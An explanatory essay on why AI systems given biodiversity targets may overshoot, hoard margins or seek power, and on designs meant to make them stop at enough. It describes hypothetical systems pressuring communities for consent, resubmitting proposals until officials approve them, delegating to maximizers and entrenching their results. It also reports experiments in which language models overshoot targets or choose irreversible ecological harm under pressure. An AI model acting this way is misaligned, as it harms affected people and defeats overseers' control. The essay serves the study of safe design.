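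Under the second rule, the system could cancel the new forest or cut the food supply by 11 per cent, and both plans would score three out of four. The last two rules, which look fairer, treat a shortage of food and a shortage of restored wetland as equally bad, though most people would not. The designer's choice of units sets priorities even when the designer states none.

A worst-score rule has another weakness when one target can no longer be met. If a frog dies out in 2027 and the system's score for extinctions is stuck at −1, S can't rise above −1, however high the other scores are. The system then has no reason to keep any other score above −1. A designer can avoid this by having the system compare plans first on their worst score, then, if those tie, on the next worst, and so on.

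### Being sure of all of them

Even when all 23 targets are feasible, meeting them together is much less certain than meeting any one. If each has a 95 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, the probability of meeting them all is

0.95²³ = 0.31

To be 95 per cent sure of meeting all 23 targets, the system needs a 99.8 per cent chance of meeting each one (0.95 to the power 1/23). Under the bell-curve model of margins, that raises the required margin from 1.64 to 2.84 standard deviations. If the land target has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the system would aim for 34.3 per cent of the world's land instead of 32.5 per cent. It would take the extra land, about 2.7 million square kilometres, only because it had 22 other targets to meet.

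The targets are unlikely to be independent. A recession would cut funding for parks, restoration and pest control together, while a good year for parks might be bad for farms.

| How the targets are related | Chance of meeting all 23 if each has 95 per cent | Margin needed for 95 per cent on all 23, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 95 per cent | 1.64 |
| Every pair has a correlation of 0.5 | 64 per cent | About 2.7 |
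| Independent | 31 per cent | 2.84 |
| Failures coincide as rarely as possible | 0 per cent | 2.85 |

Moderate correlation between targets doubles the chance of meeting all 23 at the old margins, but hardly reduces the margin needed for high confidence. Conflict between targets barely raises that margin, because failures there are so rare that it makes little difference whether they coincide. Conflict does more harm by making the levels themselves harder to reach.

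The margins also take up land. In the invented country, suppose the results for the four competing uses are independent, each with a standard deviation of one unit. To be 95 per cent sure of all four, the system needs a margin of 2.2 units on each, or about nine in total. Any two of the three changes would free no more than eight units, so the system would need all three, although any one would be enough if results were certain.

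Correlation can also push a system towards central control. Suppose 23 agencies each have an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting their own target, which gives them a 31 per cent chance of meeting all 23. A single authority over all of them would have an 80 per cent chance of meeting every target and a 20 per cent chance of meeting none. A system that maximized the probability of complete success would choose the single authority, even though it would meet about 18 targets on average and the agencies would meet nearly 22.

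### Parks and food

*Global and regional health and food security under strict conservation scenarios* (Henry, Arneth and colleagues, 2022) models the conflict between conserving land and producing food. It uses LandSyMM, a global land-use model that links crop growth to food prices, trade and diets. Its conservation scenarios exclude farming from 30 or 50 per cent of the world's land by 2040, in the areas where protection would do most to prevent extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles. The study compares deaths in 2060 under these scenarios with deaths in a reference scenario in which about 15 per cent of land stays protected.

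Much of the protected land lay in the subtropics, so farming moved to less productive places and food prices rose. People ate less of almost everything, which harmed some people and helped others.

| Cause | Change in deaths in 2060, 30 per cent protected | Change in deaths in 2060, 50 per cent protected |
|---|---|---|
| More people underweight | +87,000 | +236,000 |
| Less fruit and vegetables | +377,000 | +691,000 |
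| Less red meat | −93,000 | −297,000 |
| Fewer people overweight or obese | −167,000 | −448,000 |
| Net change per million people | +31 | +28 |

The net change is slightly smaller with 50 per cent protected, although deaths linked to being underweight nearly triple. South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa account for 83 per cent of those extra deaths. Yet sub-Saharan Africa has fewer deaths overall, because many people there can no longer afford much meat. A system scored on total deaths would therefore score well in the region even as more people there died from having too little to eat.

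Henry and colleagues describe their scenarios as an extreme case and call the number of extra deaths surprisingly small, given the assumptions. They did not model farmers' loss of income, which could make the harm worse. Allowing some farming in conserved areas would probably reduce it, and they think closing the gap between actual and achievable yields might avoid the conflict. Target 3 permits sustainable use, so the study shows the harm from a particularly strict way of meeting it, which a system whose only goal was secure parks might well choose.

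Leclere, Obersteiner and colleagues (2020), in *Bending the curve of terrestrial biodiversity needs an integrated strategy*, combined several models of land use and biodiversity to examine what else would have to change for the world to reverse losses caused by habitat conversion while feeding a growing population. With more conservation, restoration and better planning alone, the biodiversity trend turned positive around mid-century on average, though not in every model. Almost half of the expected future losses still occurred, and food prices could rise.

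When the researchers added higher yields, more trade, less food waste and more plant-based diets, more than two thirds of the losses were avoided in the models. These are the same kinds of change that freed land in the invented country. In almost all the models, the trend reversed by 2050 without conflicting with affordable food. Meyer, one of the researchers, said in a 2020 Leipzig University press release that protecting and restoring ecosystems could not achieve the reversal alone. The models covered only habitat conversion, so they don't show whether the same measures would be enough to deal with climate change or invasive species.

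### Climate measures and the rights of residents

Target 8 is to limit the harm that climate change and climate measures do to biodiversity. Forests can help with both climate change and biodiversity loss, but biofuel crops may replace the habitat that Target 3 is meant to conserve.

*Exploring the interplay between Planetary Boundaries and Sustainable Development Goals* (2025) used a language model to classify links that climate research reported between environmental limits and the UN's 17 development goals. For climate action and land use, the model labelled 38.5 per cent of the links as synergies and 38.0 per cent as trade-offs. Biofuel policies were a consistent source of conflict. The figures count reported links, so they are a poor guide to the size of each effect, but they suggest that the choice of climate measure matters more than any general conflict between climate and land.

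Target 22 restricts plans differently, by protecting the rights of indigenous peoples and local communities. Methods that choose land for its wildlife, including the one Henry and colleagues used, often select places where indigenous peoples live. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consolidated guidance notes for the targets of the Kunming-Montreal Biodiversity Framework* (2024) require free, prior and informed consent for decisions about those territories. If a community refuses, a plan that depends on its land is no longer acceptable, even if the land is cheap or the wildlife is rare.

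Whether the targets can all be met together thus depends partly on whether other people consent. This restraint is valuable, but it also gives the system a reason to influence their decision. A system scored on signed consent forms could offer a community a fair share of park income, or it could approach the community during a drought, when people badly need money. Either approach may produce a signature, so someone outside the system has to judge whether the consent was free.

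Respecting rights can also help conservation. IPBES's *Tackle Together Five Interlinked Global Crises* (2024), a press release from the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, reports that deforestation fell sharply in the Brazilian Amazon after the authorities formalized and enforced land rights. It concludes that fairness and effectiveness often go together. In such a place, a system that evicted residents to protect the forest could do worse on both Target 3 and Target 22.

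### Targets that help each other

According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's guidance, progress on Target 1, which covers spatial planning, directly supports Targets 2, 3, 5, 10 and 12. Restoration under Target 2 supports Targets 3, 8, 11 and 12, and conserved land under Target 3 helps with Targets 4, 9 and 11. For these three targets, the guidance's sections on links list only ways in which targets help one another. Conflicts appear elsewhere, for example in a question about which trade-offs governments should consider when setting their own restoration and conservation targets.

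Land restored inside conserved areas can count towards both targets, which reduces the total land they need. The guidance cites estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of the world's land is degraded, so restoring 30 per cent of that would involve 6 to 12 per cent of all land. The two targets would need up to 42 per cent of all land if the restoration were entirely outside the conserved 30 per cent, but only 30 per cent if it were all inside. The guidance also explains that Target 2 requires effective restoration to have begun by 2030, not to be complete, which makes the target easier to meet.

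The press release describes a larger body of evidence, the 2024 "nexus assessment" of biodiversity, water, food, health and climate change. The assessment covered 186 scenarios from 52 studies, each including interactions between at least three of these five areas. Scenarios that put food production first improved nutrition but harmed biodiversity, water and the climate. Focusing only on climate change could harm both food and biodiversity through competition for land.

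Other scenarios brought benefits across all five. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment*, McElwee, Harrison and colleagues (2024) concluded that such outcomes are feasible, but that reaching the highest levels in every area at once is challenging. This is more encouraging for a satisficer than for a maximizer, because a set of thresholds can be feasible even if no plan comes close to the best possible result in every area.

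IPBES also lists more than 70 measures that together support all 23 targets, and 24 of these measures each advance more than five targets. In rural Senegal, for instance, a project removed invasive water plants and reduced pollution, which left less habitat for the snails that carry a parasitic disease. Infections in children fell by 32 per cent, and residents gained better access to fresh water and a new source of income. Better farming practices, less waste and healthier diets could also allow existing farmland to feed future generations. But a measure can support a target without being enough to meet it, so the list does not prove that all 23 targets can be met at once.

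The UN's development goals give a rough idea of how often goals conflict. *Beyond Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Accelerators* (2026) looked for cases where progress on one goal helped predict later progress on another. Of the 84 links it kept, 40 were synergies and 44 were trade-offs. The environmental goals tended to improve together, while gains on land often came with slower progress on social and economic goals. These links are statistical predictions and don't establish causation, and the goals differ from the 23 biodiversity targets.

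### Whether more targets make a system safer

One commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argued that an agent with many targets would find it hard to neglect everything else. Each extra target is likely to be connected to something people care about but forgot to mention, so a plan that ruined the forgotten thing would probably miss a listed target too. The commenter thought this difficulty might grow exponentially with the number of targets. The reply was that the combined agent is still an ordinary satisficer and has all the same problems.

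The 23 targets exclude many bad plans that a land target alone would allow, such as evicting farmers to make room for parks. But nearly all the targets concern nature or the means of protecting it. A plan that doubled rents in every city could still meet them, since none covers the cost of housing.

More targets also rule out ordinary plans, so the share of extreme plans left depends on which kind the targets rule out faster. Suppose there are a million ordinary plans and a thousand extreme ones, in which the system takes control of governments. Each demanding target, such as a large cut in pollution, rules out nine in ten of the ordinary plans but only half of the extreme ones. After five such targets, about 10 ordinary plans and 31 extreme ones remain, so a plan chosen at random would probably be extreme. Adding a consent requirement that rules out one in ten of the ordinary plans but 99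 in 100 of the extreme ones would leave about nine ordinary plans and probably no extreme ones.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate where the disagreement lies. Powerful systems do better on targets that require large results, while modest systems do better on targets that restrict how a system may act. The Kunming-Montreal framework contains both kinds, but the targets for results are more likely to have numbers and the restrictions are mostly vague. A system that scored vague targets generously would therefore still have most of the pressure to produce large results, without most of the protection the restrictions were meant to provide.

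The framework's text describes the targets as meant to contribute "in a balanced manner" to the treaty's three objectives, which are conservation, sustainable use and fair sharing of the benefits from genetic resources. It does not rank the targets to resolve conflicts between them. A background paper from CMS (2023), the treaty on migratory species, quotes the rule that the targets must be "understood, acted upon, implemented, reported and evaluated" consistently with considerations that include human rights and the rights of indigenous peoples.

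The rule excludes plans that trade rights for land, but it does not help with a shortage of six units that no acceptable plan can remove. Governments can settle such a shortage by negotiation, and their voters can object. An AI system told only to balance the targets would have to invent a rule for settling it, so a safer design would send the choice back to people with the authority to make it.

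### What the 2026 review found

According to Varshney (2026), in *CBD COP17*, the global review at COP17, the October 2026 conference in Yerevan, drew on the UN's *State of Biodiversity Action* report. The report found the world on course to meet only one of the 23 targets by 2030, Target 8 on climate change. Almost 90 per cent of the parties had set national targets and more than 70 per cent had submitted reports, but fewer than half of the national targets they assessed were on track.

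Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026) reports that national targets also fell short of the global ones in scope and ambition, so meeting every national target would not achieve the global targets. The largest gaps were in raising money, reforming harmful subsidies, reducing the impact of business, and shifting to sustainable consumption.

Only about 5 per cent of countries had set a numerical target for cutting their own harmful subsidies, and some reported resistance from vested interests. Wealthier countries and other contributors were meant to provide at least $20 billion a year to developing countries by 2025. Reported international public finance totalled $17.7 billion from 2020 to 2023, or about $4.4 billion a year. Those figures stop two years before the deadline, but meeting the target required more than four times that annual average.

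In response, the conference's Yerevan Pathway calls for tackling harmful subsidies, giving developing countries more financial and technical support, aligning national budgets with the framework, and strengthening monitoring and review. The Convention on Biological Diversity reports nearly $2 billion in new funding announced at the conference. The next conference will be in Ecuador in 2028.

The targets may still be jointly feasible despite these results. Governments can miss a feasible target because reform is unpopular, and the treaty's executive secretary, Astrid Schomaker, maintains that all the targets remain achievable with major changes. But the results do show that a worst-score system would concentrate on subsidies and finance, as the Yerevan Pathway partly does. There it would face ministries and industries with a great deal to lose. If it treated their resistance as just another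 obstacle, the targets furthest behind would give it the strongest reason to seek political power.

### Language models with two targets

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can hold several quantities near fixed levels. They ran GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, ten times each on every task, with 100 steps per run.

In the simplest version, the model had to keep one quantity near a target. At each step the quantity rose by the amount the model chose to consume, then moved up or down at random. The model could not lower the quantity directly, but the random changes were slightly negative on average, so it could consume nothing and wait for the quantity to fall. The model received a penalty whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

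The second version had two such quantities, each with a target of 100. Consumption of one did not affect the other, so the model could meet both targets by applying the same method twice. Yet both models often drove one quantity far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began to overshoot on the second quantity at around step 8. From step 31 it raised its consumption by five units at almost every step, until it was consuming 325 units per step. The second quantity ended 10,978 units above its target, while the first ended three units from its target.

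Other runs failed later. In one, GPT-4o mini held both quantities near their targets for 41 steps before the second started to climb, ending 227 units too high. A separate task had two quantities with no upper limit. Each extra unit of a quantity was worth less than the last, so the models were supposed to balance the two. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku added only to the first quantity for the last 90 steps and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the quantities improved results but did not prevent all the failures.

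Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimizer, but the comparison is only partly right because a system maximizing its total score would have stopped. The models received a separate reward for each unit consumed, so consuming more raised one of the numbers they saw. But near the end of the worst run, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points for a step's consumption and lost about 110,000 for being so far above the target. Because it lost far more points than it gained, the result is weak evidence about the incentives of a system that pursues its score competently.

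The paper offers several possible explanations. A model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, or fall back on the assumption that more reward always means doing more. Training that sums several rewards may also teach models to favour a single objective. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

It also gives no overall failure rates, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to describe kinds of failure, not rank models. The three severe examples they print from the two-target task all come from GPT-4o mini. Much more capable models have since appeared, and the researchers leave tests of reasoning models to future work. The experiment does show that success with one target does not always carry over to two, even when the second adds no real conflict. A designer who measured how often each target stayed in range and averaged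 the results could miss the problem.

### Ecological choices under pressure

*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested what newer models do when a single goal competes with everything else. The models faced operational decisions in which one option served both people and nature, and another brought a short-term gain but did irreversible harm. The study presented these decisions at six levels of pressure, with 22 irreversible cases at each level. The main test used an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507.

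| Pressure | Share of cases in which the model chose irreversible harm |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 0 per cent |
| A performance target | 0 per cent |
| One metric as the sole objective | 9 per cent |
| A threat to decommission the model | 14 per cent |
| An instruction to ignore side effects | 64 per cent |
| Maximum pressure | 77 per cent |

When given a single metric to pursue, this model still avoided irreversible harm in most cases until it was instructed to disregard side effects. A language model given only the 30 per cent target may therefore apply some of the missing restraints itself, although an operator can remove many of them with a one-sentence instruction.

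Northen and Wang then further trained three versions of the model on documents about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI systems together. At maximum pressure, the most lightly trained version chose irreversible harm in 5 per cent of cases and the most heavily trained in 32 per cent. All three did much better than the original, but more intensive training did not strengthen their restraint. They also acted in all 16 control cases where action was right, such as dealing with crop pests, so they had not simply learned to refuse.

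The researchers also tested 21 deployed models and averaged each one's rate of harmful choices across the pressure levels. The averages ranged from 0 to 0.927, where 1 would mean choosing irreversible harm every time. Two leading models scored 0, but most of the 21 expressed concern for nature and still made harmful choices under pressure. A designer therefore can't assume a model's stated values will protect whatever the 23 targets leave out.

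The exact scores are less reliable than the large differences between models. Northen and Wang ran each test once, and changing the software used to run the original Qwen model lowered its average from 0.250 to 0.196. Claude models helped write the scenarios, and leading Claude models were among the best performers, so the test may favour that family. The decisions were also hypothetical and separate from one another, so no model had to pursue a target for years or choose which of 23 to give up.

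## Designs meant to make a system stop at enough

In Northen and Wang's test, a one-sentence instruction removed much of the restraint a language model had shown. Some researchers have therefore tried to build restraint into the objective or into the way a system chooses among plans. Designers can also limit a system from outside with budgets, deadlines and shutdown rules. How well each approach works on a land target depends on which incentive it weakens.

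### Targets with an upper limit

Pihlakas's homeostatic design gives each goal a set level and penalizes distance from it in either direction. If goal j has measured quantity xⱼ, set level Tⱼ and weight wⱼ, the system tries to minimize

L = Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − Tⱼ)²

With land as the only goal, this is the earlier objective (e). Squaring matters when there are several goals, because it penalizes one large miss more than several small ones with the same total. Missing one target by six points adds a penalty of 36, while missing three targets by two points each adds 12 in all, so the system works first on the goal furthest from its target. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas reports building similar methods into workforce-planning software that has run successfully for 15 years. This is good evidence that the method can balance goals in a narrow program,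 but such a program cannot buy land or lobby a minister.

Treating any excess as an error removes the reward for overshoot, but it can favour killing when the target is an animal population. Suppose the target for a recovering wolf population is 1,000, and the population reaches it while growing by 20 per cent a year. If the system does nothing for a year, there are 1,200 wolves and the loss, the square of the excess, is 40,000. If it has 200 wolves shot, the loss is zero, so it would choose the cull and repeat it the next year.

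An upper limit on a population is sometimes right, for example when too many deer are eating a forest's young trees. But the limit on wolves was meant to restrain the system, not the wolves. A designer could instead keep a floor for the population and put the upper limit on what the system does, such as how many wolves it releases or how many hectares it buys. Growth the system didn't cause would then not be penalized. Such a limit is easy to apply to released wolves but much harder to apply to a hunting law that the system helped to draft.

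As with land, the formula rewards tight control. If wolf numbers vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, the expected loss is 10,000. A target range largely removes this incentive. If any number between 800 and 1,200 incurs no loss, and the loss outside the range grows with the square of the distance from it, the expected loss falls to about 115, so perfect control would bring little more than a hundredth of its previous benefit.

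Pihlakas warns that a goal the system cannot reach may take up all its attention, because that goal always stays furthest from its set level. With equal weights, a point of progress on a target that is 40 points short counts 20 times as much as a point on one that is 2 points short. The system would work on the first target even if each point there required ten times the resources. Pihlakas thinks someone has to abandon such goals, as planners do when two requirements exclude each other. For a biodiversity target, that would mean deciding which species to stop trying to save.

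A system can still overshoot a target when its objective penalizes deviation in either direction. The small language models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested sometimes drove a quantity far above its set level, even though they lost points for doing so.

### Aspirations passed from step to step

Minimizing a squared distance is still a form of optimization. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a planner whose main goal contains nothing to maximize or minimize. The user gives the planner an aspiration, either a single value or a range. Co-author Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project on such designs.

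The planner needs a model of the world that gives the probability of each result of each action. Working backwards from the deadline, it calculates the lowest and highest expected results that any course of action could produce. These are the ends of the feasible interval. The planner can meet an aspiration inside the interval, and nothing could meet one outside it. With a single quantity such as the conserved share of land, it then repeats these steps:

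1. For each available action, find the value in that action's own feasible interval that is closest to the aspiration.
2. Choose one action freely. If its value is not the aspiration, choose a second action whose value lies on the other side.
3. Pick between the two at random, with odds that make the average equal the aspiration.
4. Carry out the action, see what happened, and set a new aspiration for the new situation.

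Suppose the aspiration is 30 per cent and one decision remains. One action is expected to yield 24 per cent and the other 36. The probability of choosing the higher one is

p = (30 − 24) / (36 − 24) = ½

Choosing each action with equal probability therefore gives an expected share of 30. If the lower action yielded 28 instead, the planner would choose the higher one a quarter of the time.

The fourth step keeps the expected share equal to the aspiration over several moves. Suppose the system first negotiates with governments, with an even chance of success. Its later actions can bring the expected share to anything from 30 to 46 per cent if the talks succeed, or from 14 to 30 per cent if they fail. Before the talks, the feasible interval therefore runs from 22 to 38 per cent, the averages of the two lower ends and the two upper ends. An aspiration of 30 per cent lies halfway along this interval,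 so the planner aims for the halfway point of whichever range it ends up in, which is 38 per cent after successful talks and 22 per cent after failed ones. The average of the two is still 30 per cent.

After bad talks, the planner settles for 22 per cent even though 30 is still possible. The general method allows other ways of passing on the aspiration, as long as they average out, so a designer could have the planner keep aiming for 30 in both cases. But after bad talks 30 is the top of the range, and the planner could reach it only by choosing the plan with the highest expected share. A planner that keeps the same target after every setback has to act like a maximizer whenever that target is the most it can still expect to achieve.

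### The ice age and the greenhouse

An average can also hide terrible outcomes, as Heitzig's group has itself warned. The crudest way to meet an aspiration is to toss a weighted coin once and then either maximize or minimize the quantity. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate, and judged only by global mean temperature, might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. If the ice age were 6 degrees too cold and the greenhouse 100 degrees too hot, a greenhouse probability of about 5.7 per cent would put the expected temperature on target.

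The planner avoids this by mixing moderate actions. If one programme of emission cuts and tree planting would leave the world 0.1 degrees too warm and another would leave it 0.1 degrees too cool, choosing between them with equal probability gives the same average as the gamble between catastrophes, but both possible outcomes are close to the target.

Getting a planner to recognize a moderate action is hard. In an example from the same group, an agent has a week to end up with 14 apples, and can pick or eat up to six a day. A rule that kept its aspiration near the middle of the feasible interval made it pick six apples on each of the first two days. A rule that favoured small daily changes made it do nothing for four days, then pick two apples, then six on each of the last two days. The agent looked only one step ahead under both rules. A restoration agency that followed the second rule would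 leave nearly all its planting until just before the deadline.

Dima and colleagues propose some more far-sighted criteria. One, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. In a world without other randomness, an agent that can bring about N different futures has a disordering potential of ln N, so gaining money or influence usually raises it. An agent with 20 possible futures scores about 3.0, and one with 20,000 about 9.9. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default, such as what a human agency usually does.

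Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any of these scores, since an imperfect measure of safety would then become one more thing to optimize. They suggest making actions with worse scores less likely, in proportion to e^(−β × score). With β set to 1, an action that left the agent with 20 futures would be 1,000 times as likely as one that left it with 20,000. This would restrain the agent from acquiring resources, but it would also penalize powers that a conservation system needs, such as the ability to create a park in any of 196 countries.

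For a threshold target, the planner works better with probabilities than with averages. The coin toss between 24 and 36 per cent misses the land target half the time. Dima and colleagues show that the planner can track whether an event happens and control its probability. A designer could ask for a 95 to 97 per cent chance of reaching the target and no more than a 1 per cent chance of anyone being evicted. Unlike an ordinary requirement of "at least 95 per cent", the upper limit of 97 per cent removes the reason to keep adding to the margin.

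The method can handle all 23 biodiversity targets, using 24 reference plans to map which combinations are achievable. But its guarantee holds only if the model of the world is correct, and nobody has a model that gives reliable probabilities for the decisions of 196 governments. So far, the method has been tested only in small simulations. It also does not address delegation, because Heitzig's group excluded from its project's scope any rule against causing other agents to maximize.

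### Choosing from a trusted set of plans

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor presented at a 2016 workshop, restrains a system by keeping it close to ordinary behaviour. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the method. The designer supplies a set of actions and weights each one, for example by how likely a person would be to take it. The system ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

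If a trusted conservation agency is equally likely to write any of 1,000 plans, a system with q = 0.01 picks one of the ten that score highest. A maximizer would always pick the highest-scoring plan possible, even if the agency would never write it.

The limit on harm follows from how the sampling works. Let γ(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted set. The quantilizer discards everything except the best plans, which have a combined probability of q, and then divides their probabilities by q so that they add up to one. No plan can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

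P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Adding this up over all the harmful plans gives the same limit for overall harm, even if the designer does not know which plans are harmful.

| Harmful plans in the trusted set | Highest chance of harm, q = 0.1 | Highest chance of harm, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 10 per cent | 100 per cent |

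*explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on LessWrong, says an extreme action is very unlikely because mild actions far outnumber extreme ones. The last row of the table shows when that fails. If 1% of plans are harmful and the system picks from the top 1%, every plan it considers could be harmful. The table shows worst cases, in which the harmful plans also score best. Harmful plans are quite likely to score best when the target is land, because evicting people without compensation leaves more money to buy it.

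MIRI also reports that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the trusted set, and that no other strategy that meets this limit does better on the system's score.

Quantilizers work well for threshold targets that are fairly easy to meet. Suppose 20 per cent of the trusted plans have a good enough chance of conserving 30 per cent of land. The designer can set q at 0.2, which makes harm at most five times as likely as under the trusted set. A smaller q would only increase the margin by which the plans meet the target.

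A quantilizer protects less against harm when the target is harder to meet. If each plan in the trusted set had an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the 23 targets, only about one plan in 8.4 million would meet them all. A quantilizer selective enough to find that plan could make harm 8.4 million times as likely as choosing at random from the trusted set, so it would offer effectively no protection. A trusted set based on what governments did about the Aichi targets would contain few plans that worked and many that put parks on land with little demand for other uses.

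Repeated choices weaken the limit too. Suppose a scheme to take control of a land registry needs three steps, each of which a trusted official would take one time in 100. The official would complete the scheme one time in a million. A system that quantilizes separately at each step with q = 0.01 could make every step 100 times as likely, and so complete the scheme every time.

Quantilizing once, over whole plans, avoids this multiplication, but ten options a month give 10⁶⁰ possible plans for five years, far too many to rank. The designer could instead divide the permitted risk among the months. But to keep harm at most 100 times as likely over 60 monthly choices, the system would have to draw from the best 93 per cent of actions each month, which is hardly different from imitating the agency.

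Unlike the other designs so far, a quantilizer offers some protection against delegation. MIRI notes that building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing a task to a maximizer is very unusual within the trusted set, the system will rarely do it. It would have been safe to assume that such delegation was very unusual for a conservation agency in 2015. Now that people routinely hand work to AI agents, a trusted set based on present behaviour might include "tell an agent to restore as many hectares as it can" as an ordinary action.

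*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a practical way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model that has learned the trusted behaviour and ask it for high-scoring examples. The post expresses doubt about how much the quantilizing adds. A language model trained on past conservation plans could produce new ones in the same style, but the plans it treats as normal would then determine which plans the system treats as safe.

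### When a large change is the assignment

Another approach is to penalize everything a system changes apart from its task. With success worth V and a penalty of λ for each unit of change D, the system maximizes

V × P(success) − λD

This is easy to picture for an AI that fetches coffee, because a good plan barely changes the world. But the land target requires changes across about 19.5 million square kilometres, and if the penalty counts all of them, the safest plan is to do nothing.

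The penalty can still be useful if it is small enough for the work to go ahead. Suppose success is worth 100 and the necessary conservation involves 20 units of change. The system will do the work as long as λ, the penalty per unit of change, is below 5. If λ is 4, buying out a hostile newspaper, which involves 5 units of change, would incur a penalty of 20. The system would therefore do it only if that raised the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. Near the threshold, no purchase could add that much.

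This doesn't account for some changes being far worse than others. Planting a forest and emptying a village might both count as one unit. Pihlakas's version puts the goal of leaving things as they are into the same sum of squares as the other goals. Because of the squaring, a further change adds little to the loss wherever little has changed so far. Once the land share has moved by 13 points, moving it another point adds 27 to the loss. The first unit of harm to residents adds only 1, so the system would choose that harm over the extra land.

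Measuring change also requires a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it is today, the system is penalized when a damaged forest recovers. If the baseline is what would have happened without the system, saving a forest from clearing counts as a change, and the system could lower its penalty by letting another forest be cleared.

MIRI describes an idea of Taylor's that fits environmental work better. The designer names a restricted domain where the system should have little impact and lets it have a large impact elsewhere. For the land target, the restricted domain could include elections, courts, the press and people's homes, but not vegetation or rivers. This depends on the designer's list being complete, but naming the institutions a system should leave alone is easier than assigning a value to every change to the world's land.

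### Budgets, expiry dates and approval

Caps on money and effort don't require anyone to measure side effects. The wetland programme showed that a cap has to cover income and subcontractors as well as the opening balance. Some targets make even a careful cap difficult. A system responsible for Target 19, for example, has to raise $200 billion a year, and any limit high enough for that would also let it buy a great deal of influence. The designer could route the money straight to accounts that governments control and give the system a small separate budget for its own expenses.

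An expiry date on a system's authority limits how long the system can keep acquiring things, but does less to prevent entrenchment, because the system can make its results hard to reverse before the authority runs out. If its score depends on the authority being renewed, the system also has a reason to influence whoever decides.

One problem with human approval is the number of decisions it requires. If the system added its 19.5 million square kilometres in parcels of 1,000, officials would have to judge 19,500 proposals, or about 20 every working day for four years. If 1 per cent of the proposals were seriously harmful and officials caught 95 per cent of those, they would still approve about ten harmful proposals.

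The real number could be much higher if the system can revise a proposal and submit it again. With the same chance of a mistake each time, a harmful proposal has a 64 per cent chance of approval within 20 attempts, and about 125 of the 195 would get through. This could happen without any intent to deceive if the system keeps searching for a version that passes. Officials could limit resubmissions and reserve close scrutiny for steps that nobody can undo, such as moving a village or introducing a predator to an island.

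### Developers' rules on stopping

AI developers also write rules that apply whatever task a model has. Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models on 14 September 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the draft requires models not to resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorized people. They must stay within the bounds their operators request and must not expand their goals on their own. Any AI system they delegate work to must operate under at least the same limits and must also honour shutdown instructions.

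The draft also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). This requirement changes the system's choice more than any adjustment to its score. Suppose a land system could reach its 30 per cent target with 99 per cent confidence by ignoring its operators' ban on buying land through shell companies, or with 60 per cent confidence by obeying it. A maximizer would ignore the ban, and a satisficer that needed 95 per cent confidence would have to ignore it too. A model that followed the code would obey the ban and accept the greater risk of missing the target.

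The rule on shutdown addresses the worst kind of entrenchment, in which a system resists changes to its target. The rule on delegation would cover the tireless copy in Byrnes's exchange with Pihlakas. Neither rule covers everything a system leaves behind, because a trust fund or a law remains in place after the model that arranged it shuts down. It is also unclear how the ban on expanding goals applies to a one-sided target, because an operator who asks for "at least 30 per cent" has not clearly forbidden 40 per cent.

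Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide how it develops its models from 2027. The draft therefore describes how future models should behave but does not establish whether training can produce that behaviour.

Other developers have similar documents and the same difficulty. Anthropic says it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight, as Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). The company's "constitution" describes the character it wants Claude to have. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes the company as saying that it uses this document at several stages of training, and that Claude itself uses it to write training examples and rank possible responses. OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), acknowledged that the models then in use did not yet fully reflect it.

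*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules and found that the best average compliance was 84 per cent. Those models are now old, and the rules covered matters such as tone and empathy as well as safety, so we cannot infer from the figure how often a current model would resist shutdown. But a rule that a model follows most of the time is a weak defence when the model makes thousands of decisions and gains most from the few in which it breaks the rule.

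The table compares the designs, assuming in each case that the system works as its designer intended.

| Design | Overshoot | Margin | Resources | Delegation | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided target | Ends the reward, but may push nature back down | Ends the reward for spare land, but rewards precision | Still useful for precision | Little effect | Remains if the target must hold over time |
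| Aspiration-based planner | Ends the reward | Limited if the aspiration is a range of probabilities | Weaker if a safety criterion counts power | Not addressed | Weaker if a safety criterion counts power |
| Quantilizer | Close to what trusted plans do, if q is large | Close to what trusted plans do, if q is large | Unlikely if very rare in the trusted set | Unlikely if very rare in the trusted set | Unlikely if very rare in the trusted set |
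| Penalty for side effects | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker if the penalty counts influence | Weaker if the penalty counts subordinates' effects | Weaker if the penalty counts lost choices |
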